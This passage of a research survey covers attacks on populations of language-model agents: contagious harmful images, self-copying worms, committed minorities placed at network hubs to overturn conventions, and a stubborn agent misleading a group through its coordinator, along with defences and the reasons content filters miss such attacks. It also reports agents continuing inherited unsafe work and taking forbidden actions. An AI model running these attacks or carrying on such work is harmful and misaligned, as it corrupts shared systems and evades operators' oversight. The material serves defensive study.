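The formula depends on population size only through $\ln N$. By this formula, an infection takes about 14 rounds longer to spread through a billion agents than through a million. The figure is lower than 17 because the formula treats growth as continuous.

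The million-agent run closely fits the round-by-round equation. Starting from one carrier in 1,024 agents, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the equation predicts that 96.3% will be infected in round 22. Gu and colleagues measured 96.2%, so almost every chat between a carrier and a clean answerer must have passed the image on. According to the equation, a single starting carrier would have needed about 17 more rounds than the 1,024 did to reach that share.

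### A cure that spreads like the infection

The threshold defines what a defence must achieve, but not how, and Gu and colleagues left a practical defence as an open problem. In *Cowpox* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed releasing a second image that spreads in the same way and displaces the first. They assumed that the defender controls only a few agents and cannot change the software of the rest.

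A defended agent chats normally, but a language model inspects its outputs for harmful content. When the inspector flags one, the agent takes the image that caused it and produces a curing image. This image ranks slightly higher in retrieval than the harmful one but leads to ordinary conversation. It replaces the harmful image in the defended agent's album, and from there it travels from asker to answerer like any other picture. An infected agent that receives the cure still has the harmful image, but its retrieval software now picks the cure. (Another form of immunisation plants a memory in each agent beforehand instead of letting a cure circulate.)

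Wu and colleagues model this as a contest. Let $r$ be the infected share and $q$ the cured share. When a cured agent questions an infected one, it converts it with probability $\epsilon$. When an infected agent questions a cured one, it converts it back with probability $\eta$. With some simplifying assumptions, the shares change as follows:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta r(1-r-q) - (\epsilon-\eta)\,rq\right]$$

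$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\left[\epsilon(1-q) - \eta r\right]$$

The infection provably disappears if $\epsilon > \eta$. The infected share $r$ and the cured share $q$ cannot add up to more than 100%, so $r \le 1-q$. If $\epsilon > \eta$, then $\epsilon(1-q)$ is larger than $\eta r$ as long as any agent remains uncured, so the cured share rises until it reaches 100% and no infected agents are left. The condition does not include the infection chance $\beta$, so a more contagious image infects more agents along the way, but the infection still disappears.

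The proof assumes a very large population, random pairs and agents that never lose either image. It also starts when an agent already carries the cure, so it omits the time before a defended agent meets the harmful image and recognises it. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the cure converts clean agents as easily as infected ones. The curing image ranks highest when an agent's recent chats contain harmful content, and a clean agent's chats contain none. The proof avoids this problem by assuming an unlimited chat history, whereas the agents in the main experiments remembered three exchanges. When Wu and colleagues lengthened the history, the infection peaked lower.

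They tested the defence on 128 agents, four of them defended, against four versions of the image attack.

| Measure | No defence | Four defended agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest infection rate in any round | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Infection rate in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Agents infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

The cure ended the outbreak but prevented few infections. That may be acceptable for a company that needs its agents to resume work, but a researcher who needs 50 uncontaminated rounds would have to discard the run. With 16 defended agents, the infection peak fell to about 40%. With four defended agents in a population of 512, the peak came later and was higher.

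The inspector did not need to be very accurate, because a defended agent usually sees the same image several times. When asked once about each output, it missed 12.5% of harmful ones. However, it needs visible harm to flag, so it would probably miss an image that spread without obvious signs and took effect only later.

### An attacker who adapts

An attacker can respond to a cure with a new harmful image that outranks it. Wu and colleagues tested this by reworking the curing image into a harmful one and releasing it in round 65, which caused a second, smaller wave of infection. They argue that the defender has the easier task, because a cure mainly has to rank highly, while a harmful image must also cause harm. They conclude that every harmful image has a cure that outranks it. Even if that is right, the defender has to find the cure after the new image has started spreading, and an attacker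 with several images ready can start one wave after another.

In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object that a shared cure also makes the agents alike. When they reran Cowpox on LLaVA-1.5, the pictures agents retrieved were on average only 69% to 78% as varied as in a clean population. Wu and colleagues themselves noticed that defended agents tended to choose one or two cures and that conversations could become monotonous. In a study of what agents talk about, the cure would change the collective outcome.

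Ma and colleagues instead have every agent check itself. Before a real chat, the agent's model simulates a few in which it plays different characters. Different characters should choose different pictures and say different things, so if they keep choosing the same picture and giving similar replies, the software treats the agent as infected. If the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the software deletes the newest picture. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the album and tests each part to narrow down where the harmful image is.

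When four of the 128 agents carried the image at the start, at most 5.5% of agents ever became infected with this method, compared with 94.5% to 100% in the rerun of Cowpox. Much of this advantage comes from assuming access to all 128 agents, whereas Cowpox runs on only four. With that access, the method often removed the image before the first chat. It also roughly doubles the running time. In a separate test, the software removed 97.7% of harmful images but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones.

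The comparison is also flawed because the reported infection figures for two of the four models tested, InternVL2 and InstructBLIP, are identical to the last digit, both for the undefended attack and for Cowpox. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker could not easily evade their check, because an image that is always retrieved necessarily reduces variety, but they did not report testing an attack designed to evade it.

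### Mixed models and newer agents

Both sets of equations give every agent the same chance of infection. Gu and colleagues tested a population in which half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP. Nearly all the agents in both halves became infected, but the attacker had prepared the image for both models. Wu and colleagues mixed two language models with two kinds of retrieval software, and the harmful image spread less well. The cure worked almost as well as before, since it only has to be retrieved instead of the harmful image.

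Mixing in models that resist completely would help more. In the earlier case with $R_0 = 4$, if half the agents cannot carry the image, a carrier meets a susceptible agent half as often and infects two others instead of four. According to the infection equation, the infection then settles at 50% of the susceptible half, or 25% of the population. To end it, at least three quarters of the agents would have to be resistant. In general, the required share is $1 - 1/R_0$, the formula epidemiologists use for herd immunity.

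Estimates of $R_0$ for newer agents vary widely. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a self-copying attack in a network where every agent contacts five others per cycle and someone cleans 5% of infected agents per cycle. Each contact succeeded 40% of the time with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model tested, and 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The resulting $R_0$ is between 21 and 32, and about 95% of agents would remain infected even with Kimi-K2.5. In the simulated workplaces of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where assistants exchange only files, each agent infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others. The attacks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. By the herd-immunity formula, stopping an infection would require at least 95% of agents to be resistant for the higher range, and roughly a quarter to a half for the lower range.

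An infection may not need an attacker to start it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent can drift into an unsafe strategy by accident and that others then adopt it. They gave agents 20 tasks and recorded forbidden actions. On normal tasks, the four model set-ups they tested took such actions 0% to 5% of the time. When an agent inherited another's half-finished unsafe work, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%, higher than when a user asked for the same harm directly. This shows that agents which rarely start an unsafe plan may readily continue one. The researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves and measured only the next agent's response, so they did not demonstrate a chain of infections.

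### Uneven contact

Random pairing gives every agent the same number of contacts. Few real networks work like that, and how far an attack spreads can depend on how many connections an agent has, especially if that agent is a hub. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw this even in a team of six coding agents. When the first infected agent could message only one other agent, which could reach the rest, the researchers' self-spreading ideas seldom got past that second agent.

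*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured how unevenly infection spread in its workplaces of 30 assistants. Assistants that read an infected file took up the attacker's goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run.

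An average $R_0$ does not show this pattern, and neither does a single recovery rate. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and started chains that accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Wiping an assistant's memory counts as recovery in the equations, but the assistant can be reinfected by the next infected file it opens. The researchers suggest screening the most widely shared files first, which could block much of the spread with less work than checking every file.

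## Small committed groups that overturn a population's convention

A committed minority of agents can shift a population's behaviour by repeating a single permitted word and never switching to another. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which pairs of agents score points for independently choosing the same word. In one set of simulations, about 260 committed agents in the best-connected positions were typically enough to change the word that a population of 10,000 used.

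### How a shared word emerges

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested four language models on the game, usually in populations of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. Every interaction followed the same steps.

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. It gives each agent's model the rules, the permitted names in random order, and a record of that agent's last five interactions.
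3. Each model picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The software adds the result to both agents' memories and drops any interaction older than the last five.

The prompt instructs the model to maximise its own player's points, and no agent earns anything for group-wide agreement. The prompt describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2", although the software draws a new partner each time, and it never mentions a population.

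Populations running on three of the four models still settled on a single letter by round 15, with ten to choose from. Those running on Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. After one interaction, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept a letter that had matched their partner's 99.4% of the time and dropped one that had failed to match 97.3% of the time. A slightly more common letter matches more often, so more agents keep it and it becomes more common still.

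Shared habits can also form outside the laboratory. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents started using a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. De Marzo, Albore and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied how the agents chose where to write and what to call themselves, and attributed the group's behaviour to copying.

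### A preference that no single agent shows

When Ashery and colleagues allowed only two letters, Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each about half the time, but populations running on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs. Llama 2 populations did so in 36 of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations chose M in 26 of 40, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

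This is collective bias, a preference in the group's choices beyond any its members have at the start. It comes from how the models respond to their memories. After a Llama 3.1 agent plays M against Q and then Q against M, it picks M next 84.8% of the time. If the letters are swapped throughout that history, an unbiased agent would pick Q equally often, but Llama 3.1 picks it only 45.1% of the time. Testing the model with an empty memory cannot reveal this difference.

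Ashery and colleagues use "strong convention" for the name that a population tends to reach and "weak convention" for its rival. A weak convention is usually easier for an attacker to overturn.

### Why there is a tipping point

The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention in at least half of the runs. A simplified population shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose ordinary agents use whichever word most of their last five partners used. Let $p$ be the committed share of the population and $s$ the share of all choices that are the new word. The chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners used the new word is

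$$B(s) = 10s^3(1-s)^2 + 5s^4(1-s) + s^5$$

Committed agents always use the new word and ordinary agents use it with probability $B(s)$, so the population is at rest when

$$s = p + (1-p)\,B(s)$$

If 15% of agents are committed, a population that starts with the old word settles at $s \approx 20\%$. About 6% of ordinary agents are using the new word at any moment, but they soon switch back. Above roughly 16.5%, the only remaining solution is $s = 1$. Agents that switch then expose others to the new word, and agents adopt it faster than they return to the old one, until everyone uses it. A small increase in the number of committed agents can therefore let an attacker convert the whole population.

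Language models follow less regular rules, so the size of the committed group needed to overturn a convention varies. Ashery and colleagues started with populations whose agents remembered only the established letter, then introduced agents that always played the other one. They counted the convention as overturned when both agents again played the same letter in 95% of recent interactions.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed against the strong convention | Committed agents needed against the weak convention |
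|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Both ends of the 2% to 67% range need careful interpretation. The 2% is a single agent out of 48, from three runs in which agents remembered three interactions instead of five. At 67%, the committed group is a majority. The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q with no committed agents present, so a researcher who skipped these control runs could have wrongly attributed the change to an attacker.

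Ashery and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with human groups in which the critical mass was 25%. Theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%, and *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) argues that much smaller groups may be enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the human figure, with a critical mass one agent short of 25%. The other language models were further from it, so a designer cannot assume the human figure holds for a simulated population.

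Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found similar differences between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed with it, while GPT-4o mini could change its opinion when only a minority disagreed.

Removing the attackers may not restore the old convention. Once a population has switched, its agents remember only successful interactions with the new word, and such a consensus lasted in most of the populations that Ashery and colleagues left undisturbed. Llama 3.1's weak convention would be an exception, because those agents would drift back. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that a few adversarial agents can also shift a population's opinions permanently, even if the manipulation later stops.

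### What changes with group size

Calling a language model for every choice is too expensive in a population of thousands. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the live model with a table of its choices. With two words, an interaction has four possible results, because each partner can say either word. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can therefore be in

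$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1365$$

different memory states. Flint and colleagues described each state to the model once and recorded the probability it gave to each word. A simulated agent looks up its current state and draws a word with those probabilities. When the researchers compared these simulations with populations of live models, the results agreed closely.

They extracted such rules from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4. The agents chose between the words in eleven socially loaded pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young". Interaction strengthened some of the models' initial preferences, reversed a few, and created preferences where the models had none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

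Larger groups were also more predictable. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 59.9% with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tested ten GPT-4o agents would see "White" win more than a quarter of the time, but this would almost never happen in a large deployment. In a statement from City St George's, University of London, the researchers conclude that developers need to test a range of group sizes.

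For very large populations, Flint and colleagues describe the game with one equation per memory state:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents in state $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting one in state $j$. The first term counts agents leaving the state and the double sum counts agents arriving. The equations show whether a small disturbance to a consensus grows or dies away. In most of the cases studied, a consensus on the strong word is stable. A consensus on the weak word is stable in only some cases. In the others, a handful of dissenters may be enough to start a change that continues by itself.

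Flint and colleagues let any agent meet any other. The main effects of group size remained in a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices.

### Ten thousand agents on a network

The first measurements of critical mass for language-model agents on a network came from Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They reused the extracted rules and the eleven word pairs. Their simulations of how conventions form covered populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, and they ran the attacks on populations of 10,000. They compared four topologies:

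- **Fully connected:** any agent can meet any other.
- **Uneven:** every agent has at least four connections, most have only a few more, and a small number of hubs have up to 100. The average is 8.6.
- **Nearly even:** the minimum is again four, but large hubs are rare. The average is 4.8.
- **Regular:** every agent has exactly four connections, placed at random.

At the start of each attack, every ordinary agent remembers five successful interactions with the established word. The attacker's agents always say the other word. To find the critical mass, Passaro and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times with a given number of committed agents. If the population switched in at least half of the runs, they tried fewer committed agents, and otherwise they tried more. This method, bisection, halves the range of possible answers at each step, so seven steps narrow it from the whole population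 to less than one percentage point.

On the uneven and nearly even networks, the committed agents held either the best-connected positions, random positions or the least-connected ones. Each percentage below is the median of 88 results, one for every combination of four models, eleven word pairs and two choices of established word.

| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | Nearly even network |
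|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% (260 agents) | 6.4% (640 agents) |
| Random | 16.0% (1,600 agents) | 12.8% (1,280 agents) |
| Least connected | 34.9% (3,490 agents) | 15.4% (1,540 agents) |

An attacker on the uneven network typically needed about six times as many agents at random positions as at hubs, and about thirteen times as many at the least-connected positions. Targeting hubs never required more agents than the alternatives. The results varied widely, however. The average for hubs on the uneven network was 9.0%, more than three times the median, because some combinations of model and words were far more resistant. In seven conditions, all with the least-connected positions, the convention changed only when the entire population was committed.

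The 2.6% figure (260 agents) is also approximate, because the search stopped once it had located each critical mass to within one percentage point (100 agents). This imprecision hardly affects the comparison between hubs and random positions.

### Why hubs are so effective

In these simulations, the software picks a connection at random and the two agents it joins play the game. An agent with more connections therefore plays more often. Over $t$ rounds of 10,000 interactions each, an agent with $k$ connections takes part in an average of

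$$n_k(t) = \frac{2kt}{\langle k \rangle}$$

interactions, where $\langle k \rangle$ is the average number of connections. On the uneven network, that is about 23 interactions per round for an agent with 100 connections and slightly less than one for an agent with four.

The three medians for the uneven network are 260 agents at hubs, 1,600 at random positions and 3,490 at the least-connected positions, but they correspond to almost the same share of interactions. The network's 10,000 agents have about 86,400 connections in total, counting each link once for each agent it joins. The 250 best-connected agents average 55 connections each, so 260 agents at hubs have about 16% of the total. The 1,600 agents at random positions also have about 16%, and the 3,490 least-connected agents, which mostly have four connections each, have between 16% and 17%. The same calculation gives about 13% for all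 three placements on the nearly even network.

This is a rough estimate from medians, and individual cases may differ, but it suggests that the share of conversations an attacker takes part in matters more than the number of agents the attacker controls. An attacker who controls hubs needs fewer agents because each hub takes part in many conversations.

The advantage would probably shrink if the software picked an agent first and then one of its neighbours. By a similar estimate, the 250 best-connected agents would take part in about 9% of conversations instead of 16%. Passaro and colleagues used this rule to study how fast populations agree, but they report no tests of attacks under it.

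### Models that respond differently to the network

For every model, the critical mass was smallest when committed agents occupied hubs, but the effect of the topology itself varied. The next table gives the median critical mass when committed agents were placed at random.

| Model | Established convention | Regular | Nearly even | Uneven | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
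| Llama 3.1 | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ's weak conventions, conventions were hardest to overturn in a fully connected population, where any two agents could meet, and easiest on the regular network. A test on a fully connected population would therefore overstate their security. For example, overturning Phi-4's weak conventions took a committed group of 10.2% of agents on the regular network and 26.2% in the fully connected population.

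Llama's strong conventions showed the reverse order, so a test on a fully connected population would understate their security. Topology had no consistent effect on QwQ's strong conventions. Llama's weak conventions were so fragile that topology hardly mattered. For six of the nine word pairs in that comparison, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention. Passaro and colleagues do not explain Llama's reversal, so a designer cannot yet use results from one model to predict how network topology will affect another.

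Llama populations that started with the convention "her" switched to "his" without any attacker, and those that started with "short" switched to "tall". Passaro and colleagues left these two cases out of the model comparison because there was no lasting convention to overturn.

### Changing the outcome through the connections

An attacker who controls the connections between agents might not need committed agents. For most combinations of model and words, the same word won on every network, but GPT-4o populations were an exception in two cases. When 100,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", every fully connected population settled on "she" and every population on a regular network settled on "he", although only the pattern of contacts differed.

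Connections can also determine whether a population agrees at all. Large Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never settled on either word when everyone could meet everyone, but always did on the regular network. Agents with a few fixed partners can agree locally first, and the agreement then spreads. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the connections before every interaction, the populations again failed to agree. Someone who controls a message router could in principle prevent a group from agreeing by reshuffling contacts in the same way. The researchers studied this effect as a property of networks and did not test it as an attack.

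Sparse networks also slowed agreement. QwQ populations choosing between "she" and "he" took 12.2 times as long to agree on the regular network, with four connections per agent, as in a fully connected population. With 16 connections per agent, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any word pair.

### Why a content filter finds nothing

Like the newcomers who praised the park, the attacker doesn't compromise any ordinary agents and sends only a word that the rules allow. Passaro and colleagues point out that this distinguishes the attack from prompt injections, jailbreaks and planted falsehoods.

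A content filter has nothing to block, because the attacker's messages contain no hidden instruction, harmful request or false statement, and honest agents may use the same word. A filter that searched for text repeated by many agents would flag the established convention first.

The attacker's behaviour is easier to notice than the content of its messages. At the start of an attack, a committed agent matches almost none of its partners but never changes its word. Operators could monitor for this behaviour, but an honest agent with a firm preference would behave the same way. An attacker might also occasionally play the majority's word to avoid notice. Passaro and colleagues did not measure how many more agents the attack would then require.

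They also place the committed agents at hubs without accounting for how an attacker would gain those positions. An attacker could take over existing hubs, but the attack would then begin by compromising individual agents. Otherwise the attacker has to bring in new agents and build up their connections. The figure of 260 agents is only the size of the group needed, not a measure of how hard it is to put that group in place.

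### How far the results reach

The naming game is far simpler than a simulated town. Agents choose between two words, remember five interactions and have no reason to prefer either word. A convention might be harder to overturn if agents lost something by changing it. With more than two words, an attacker could also take an indirect route. Moving a population to a third word and then to the attacker's choice, for example, might take fewer agents than moving it there directly. *Indirect tipping*, a companion study by Flint and others, examines such routes, which Passaro and colleagues say change what an attack requires.

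The network simulations use tables of extracted probabilities instead of running a live model. Flint and colleagues checked such tables against live populations in which anyone could meet anyone, and Passaro and colleagues assume that the same probabilities apply on a network. This assumption is reasonable when the prompt contains nothing about the network. It might fail if agents know who their partners are and give more weight to what well-known agents say, which could make hubs even more powerful.

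All four models are also older than those companies now deploy, and each population contained copies of only one model. The thresholds differ so much among the four that none is a safe estimate for a newer model or a mixed population. The advantage of hubs is better supported, because it appeared in all four models and on both networks where the researchers compared positions.

### Protecting hubs and limiting reach

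Two defences follow from these results, though none of the naming-game studies tests either. The first is to protect the hubs. On the uneven network, only 250 of the 10,000 agents (2.5%) have 36 or more connections, so a defender could check their identity and behaviour much more thoroughly than would be practical for the whole population. An attacker shut out of the hubs would have to use less-connected positions, where the typical attack needs many more agents.

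The other defence is to limit how many connections or conversations any one agent can have. An attacker who could choose the best positions needed 260 agents on the uneven network and 640 on the nearly even one, but an attacker with random positions needed 1,600 on the uneven network and only 1,280 on the nearly even one. Limiting connections could therefore make attacks harder for someone who can reach the hubs but easier for someone who can't. Limiting how often each agent speaks, but not its connections, might avoid this trade-off. Either limit would change the simulation, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to study a society with hubs.

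Limits on reach may also fail if committed agents can move to new neighbours. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*, simulated simple agents, without language models, that adopt whichever of two behaviours is more common around them. Committed agents could occasionally swap places with a neighbour. In many set-ups, the whole population eventually adopted the committed minority's behaviour, and the committed agents' movement sped this up the most.

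If language-model agents behave similarly, a cap on an agent's connections would also require a limit on how often it can replace them. The length of a security test would also matter. Ashery and colleagues gave most of their populations 30 rounds to switch, but a convention that survives 30 rounds could still fall later.

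## One stubborn agent in a group that forms opinions

In the naming game, a convention changed abruptly once enough agents were committed to another word. Agents that discuss a question and hold beliefs of varying strength can change their opinions more gradually, and one agent that never changes its own may be enough to sway all the others.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe a run in which six agents had to choose a software tool for sending a text message and checking an account balance. The five honest agents initially chose the correct tool, SMS_v2. The attacker's agent argued that the obvious name was a decoy and that the right tool was petFood. This agent could exchange messages only with the hub, which linked the other agents. The hub switched to petFood in the first round of discussion, and the other four honest agents switched in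 the second. All five still chose petFood in round ten. This is a persuasion cascade, in which agents that the attacker has persuaded go on to persuade others.

The attacker in this study controls one or more agents by prompting them. These agents must use the same message format and speak in the same rounds as the others. The attacker cannot change other agents' instructions or the connections between agents, and it does not know the other agents' prompts or the network's layout. All agents run on models of equal ability. In the experiments, the researchers gave one agent a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to defend that answer as its own view. The attack succeeds if the group settles on the attacker's answer or most agents adopt it. It is therefore an attack on group dynamics, although it needs one compromised agent to start.

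### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Abedini and colleagues describe these discussions with a model of human opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), it extends the older DeGroot model, in which people simply average the opinions around them. Friedkin and Johnsen added a lasting pull towards each person's original opinion.

Let $b_i(t)$ be agent $i$'s belief in round $t$, such as the probability it gives to one answer. The next belief is

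$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

- The first term is the pull of the starting belief $s_i$, which the agent held before any discussion. Its weight $\gamma_i$ is the agent's stubbornness.
- The second term is retention of the current belief. A high $\alpha_i$ means that the agent moves only a little each round.
- The third term is the influence of neighbours. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of attention that agent $i$ gives to neighbour $j$, and these shares add up to 1.

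With stubbornness 0.2 and retention 0.5, for example, an agent's new belief is 20% its starting belief, 40% its current belief and 40% its neighbours' beliefs. The agents argue in ordinary language and report a probability for each answer, without calculating any of this themselves. The researchers fit the equation to those probabilities afterwards.

### A group of five

Suppose four honest agents start at 0, meaning that they give the attacker's answer no credence, and the attacker stays at 1. Everyone talks to everyone, each agent weighs its four neighbours equally, and retention is zero. By symmetry the honest agents always share the same belief. If $w$ is the weight each gives the attacker, they come to rest at the value $x$ for which

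$$x = (1-\gamma)\,[\,w + (1-w)\,x\,], \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,w}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,w}$$

| Stubbornness $\gamma$ | Honest agents | Attacker's weight $w$ | Honest agents' final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

If the honest agents have no stubbornness, they end up fully convinced however little weight they give the attacker, because nothing pulls them back. A smaller weight only delays this. After ten rounds their belief is 0.94 if the attacker's weight is 0.25 and 0.40 if it is 0.05. Retention also only delays it. Once the honest agents have some stubbornness, all three defences that Abedini and colleagues derive from the model lower the final belief: making honest agents more resistant, giving the attacker less weight, and adding honest agents.

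Stubborn agents resist good arguments as well as bad ones. If two honest agents in a group of five start with opinions of 0 and 1, they end up 0.17 apart when stubbornness is 0.2 and 0.44 apart when it is 0.5, so the group may never agree. An honest agent that is stubborn and wrong also pulls the others towards its mistake.

Adding agents requires more computation, since five agents that all message one another send 20 messages per round and ten send 90. The added agents help only if they reduce the share of attention that the honest agents give the attacker. An attacker that keeps 5% of everyone's attention moves the honest agents to 0.17 whether there are four of them or four thousand.

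Defenders can reduce the attacker's weight without adding agents or making existing ones more stubborn, but they have to identify the attacker first, and a mistake reduces an honest agent's influence.

### Hubs, leaves and several attackers

Abedini and colleagues compared a fully connected group with a star, in which one agent, the hub, talks to all the others, and the others, the leaves, talk only to the hub. They tested six models on 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool. They measured attack success as the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that the group answers correctly without an attacker.

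The middle column below shows the average belief the equation gives for six agents with stubbornness 0.2, zero retention and equal attention to all neighbours. The experiments counted agents that switched, so only the ranking of values within each column can be compared.

| Attacker's position | Honest agents' average belief in the model | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 65% |
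| Fully connected group | 0.44 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 0.28 | 24% |

The hub of a star network is powerful because the leaves hear from nobody else. If agents divide their attention equally, the attacker's effect shrinks towards zero as the population grows when the attacker is in a fully connected group or at a leaf, but stays at 0.80 when the attacker is at the hub. Many teams of agents use a star with a coordinator at the hub, so the coordinator is the agent most worth protecting.

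Success rates differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the attacker at the hub and honest agents of medium agreeableness and persuasiveness, success ranged from 12% for MiniMax-M2.5 on the tool questions to 89% for Ministral-3-14B on the common-sense ones. In runs without an attacker, the same measure was between 0% and 14%.

Some results contradict the model, which implies that more agreeable agents are easier to mislead. They usually were when the attacker was at the hub, but in fully connected groups, highly agreeable GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B agents were misled less often than moderately agreeable ones. This is probably because the prompts told highly agreeable agents to move further when several peers agreed, and most peers in a fully connected group had the right answer. An agent that follows the majority can ignore a lone attacker, while one that averages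 beliefs always moves a little towards it. When the attacker is at the hub, it is each leaf's only neighbour, so the leaf has no honest majority to follow.

Abedini and colleagues' theory allows for several attackers, but every experiment they report has only one. In the theory, agents without stubbornness adopt the attackers' answer if the attackers agree, and a mixture of their answers if they don't. In the group of five with stubbornness 0.2, adding a second attacker with the same message would raise the honest agents' final belief from 0.5 to 0.62.

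In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran discussions among 50 Llama 3.2 agents, of which up to ten were stubborn and never moved from "strongly agree". They measured opinions on a scale from −2 to 2. When the topic was the regulation of AI safety, the other agents shifted by an average of 0.02 points with no stubborn agents, 0.25 with two, 0.68 with four and 1.49 with ten.

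On the other three topics, opinions moved by 0.66 to 0.78 points even with no stubborn agents. On climate change, the shift was 0.61 points with two stubborn agents and 0.77 with none, so the two agents made no visible difference. As with Llama 3.1's weak conventions in the naming game, part of the change came from the model's own drift. Berjawi and colleagues promoted only the "agree" side, so their results do not show how hard it would be to push opinions against that drift.

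### Testing resistance and group size

In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, attacks generally succeeded less often with eight agents than with four, though the larger group helped less when the attacker was the hub. Of the changes to the honest agents' character, making them argue more forcefully reduced attack success most consistently. In fully connected groups of moderately agreeable Gemini 3 Flash agents, it cut success from 63% to 25% on the common-sense questions. In terms of the equation, forceful honest agents probably take attention away from the attacker. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, remained easy to mislead under every prompt.

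Larger groups may lose their advantage against a better attacker. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) trained a model to mislead a group from inside. The model remained effective when the number of honest agents rose from four to eight and the discussion grew from 10 rounds to 50. It failed when it could talk to only one agent, for instance when its only connection was to a stubborn agent at the hub of the network.

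The same study found that training agents against an earlier version of the insider made them harder to mislead without making them worse at the task. Trained agents answered 71.3% of questions correctly without an attack and 68.8% with one, while untrained agents answered 68.9% correctly without an attack. The training also worked against a different attack, under which trained agents answered 68.1% correctly and untrained agents 42.8%. Training agents this way is more promising than prompting them to be stubborn, because the trained agents apparently still accepted good arguments, but it requires access to their weights.

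### How well the equation fits

The equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in agents' reported beliefs over ten rounds, depending on the model and the questions. It fitted Gemini 3 Flash best and Ministral-3-14B worst. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to rounds 1 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation.

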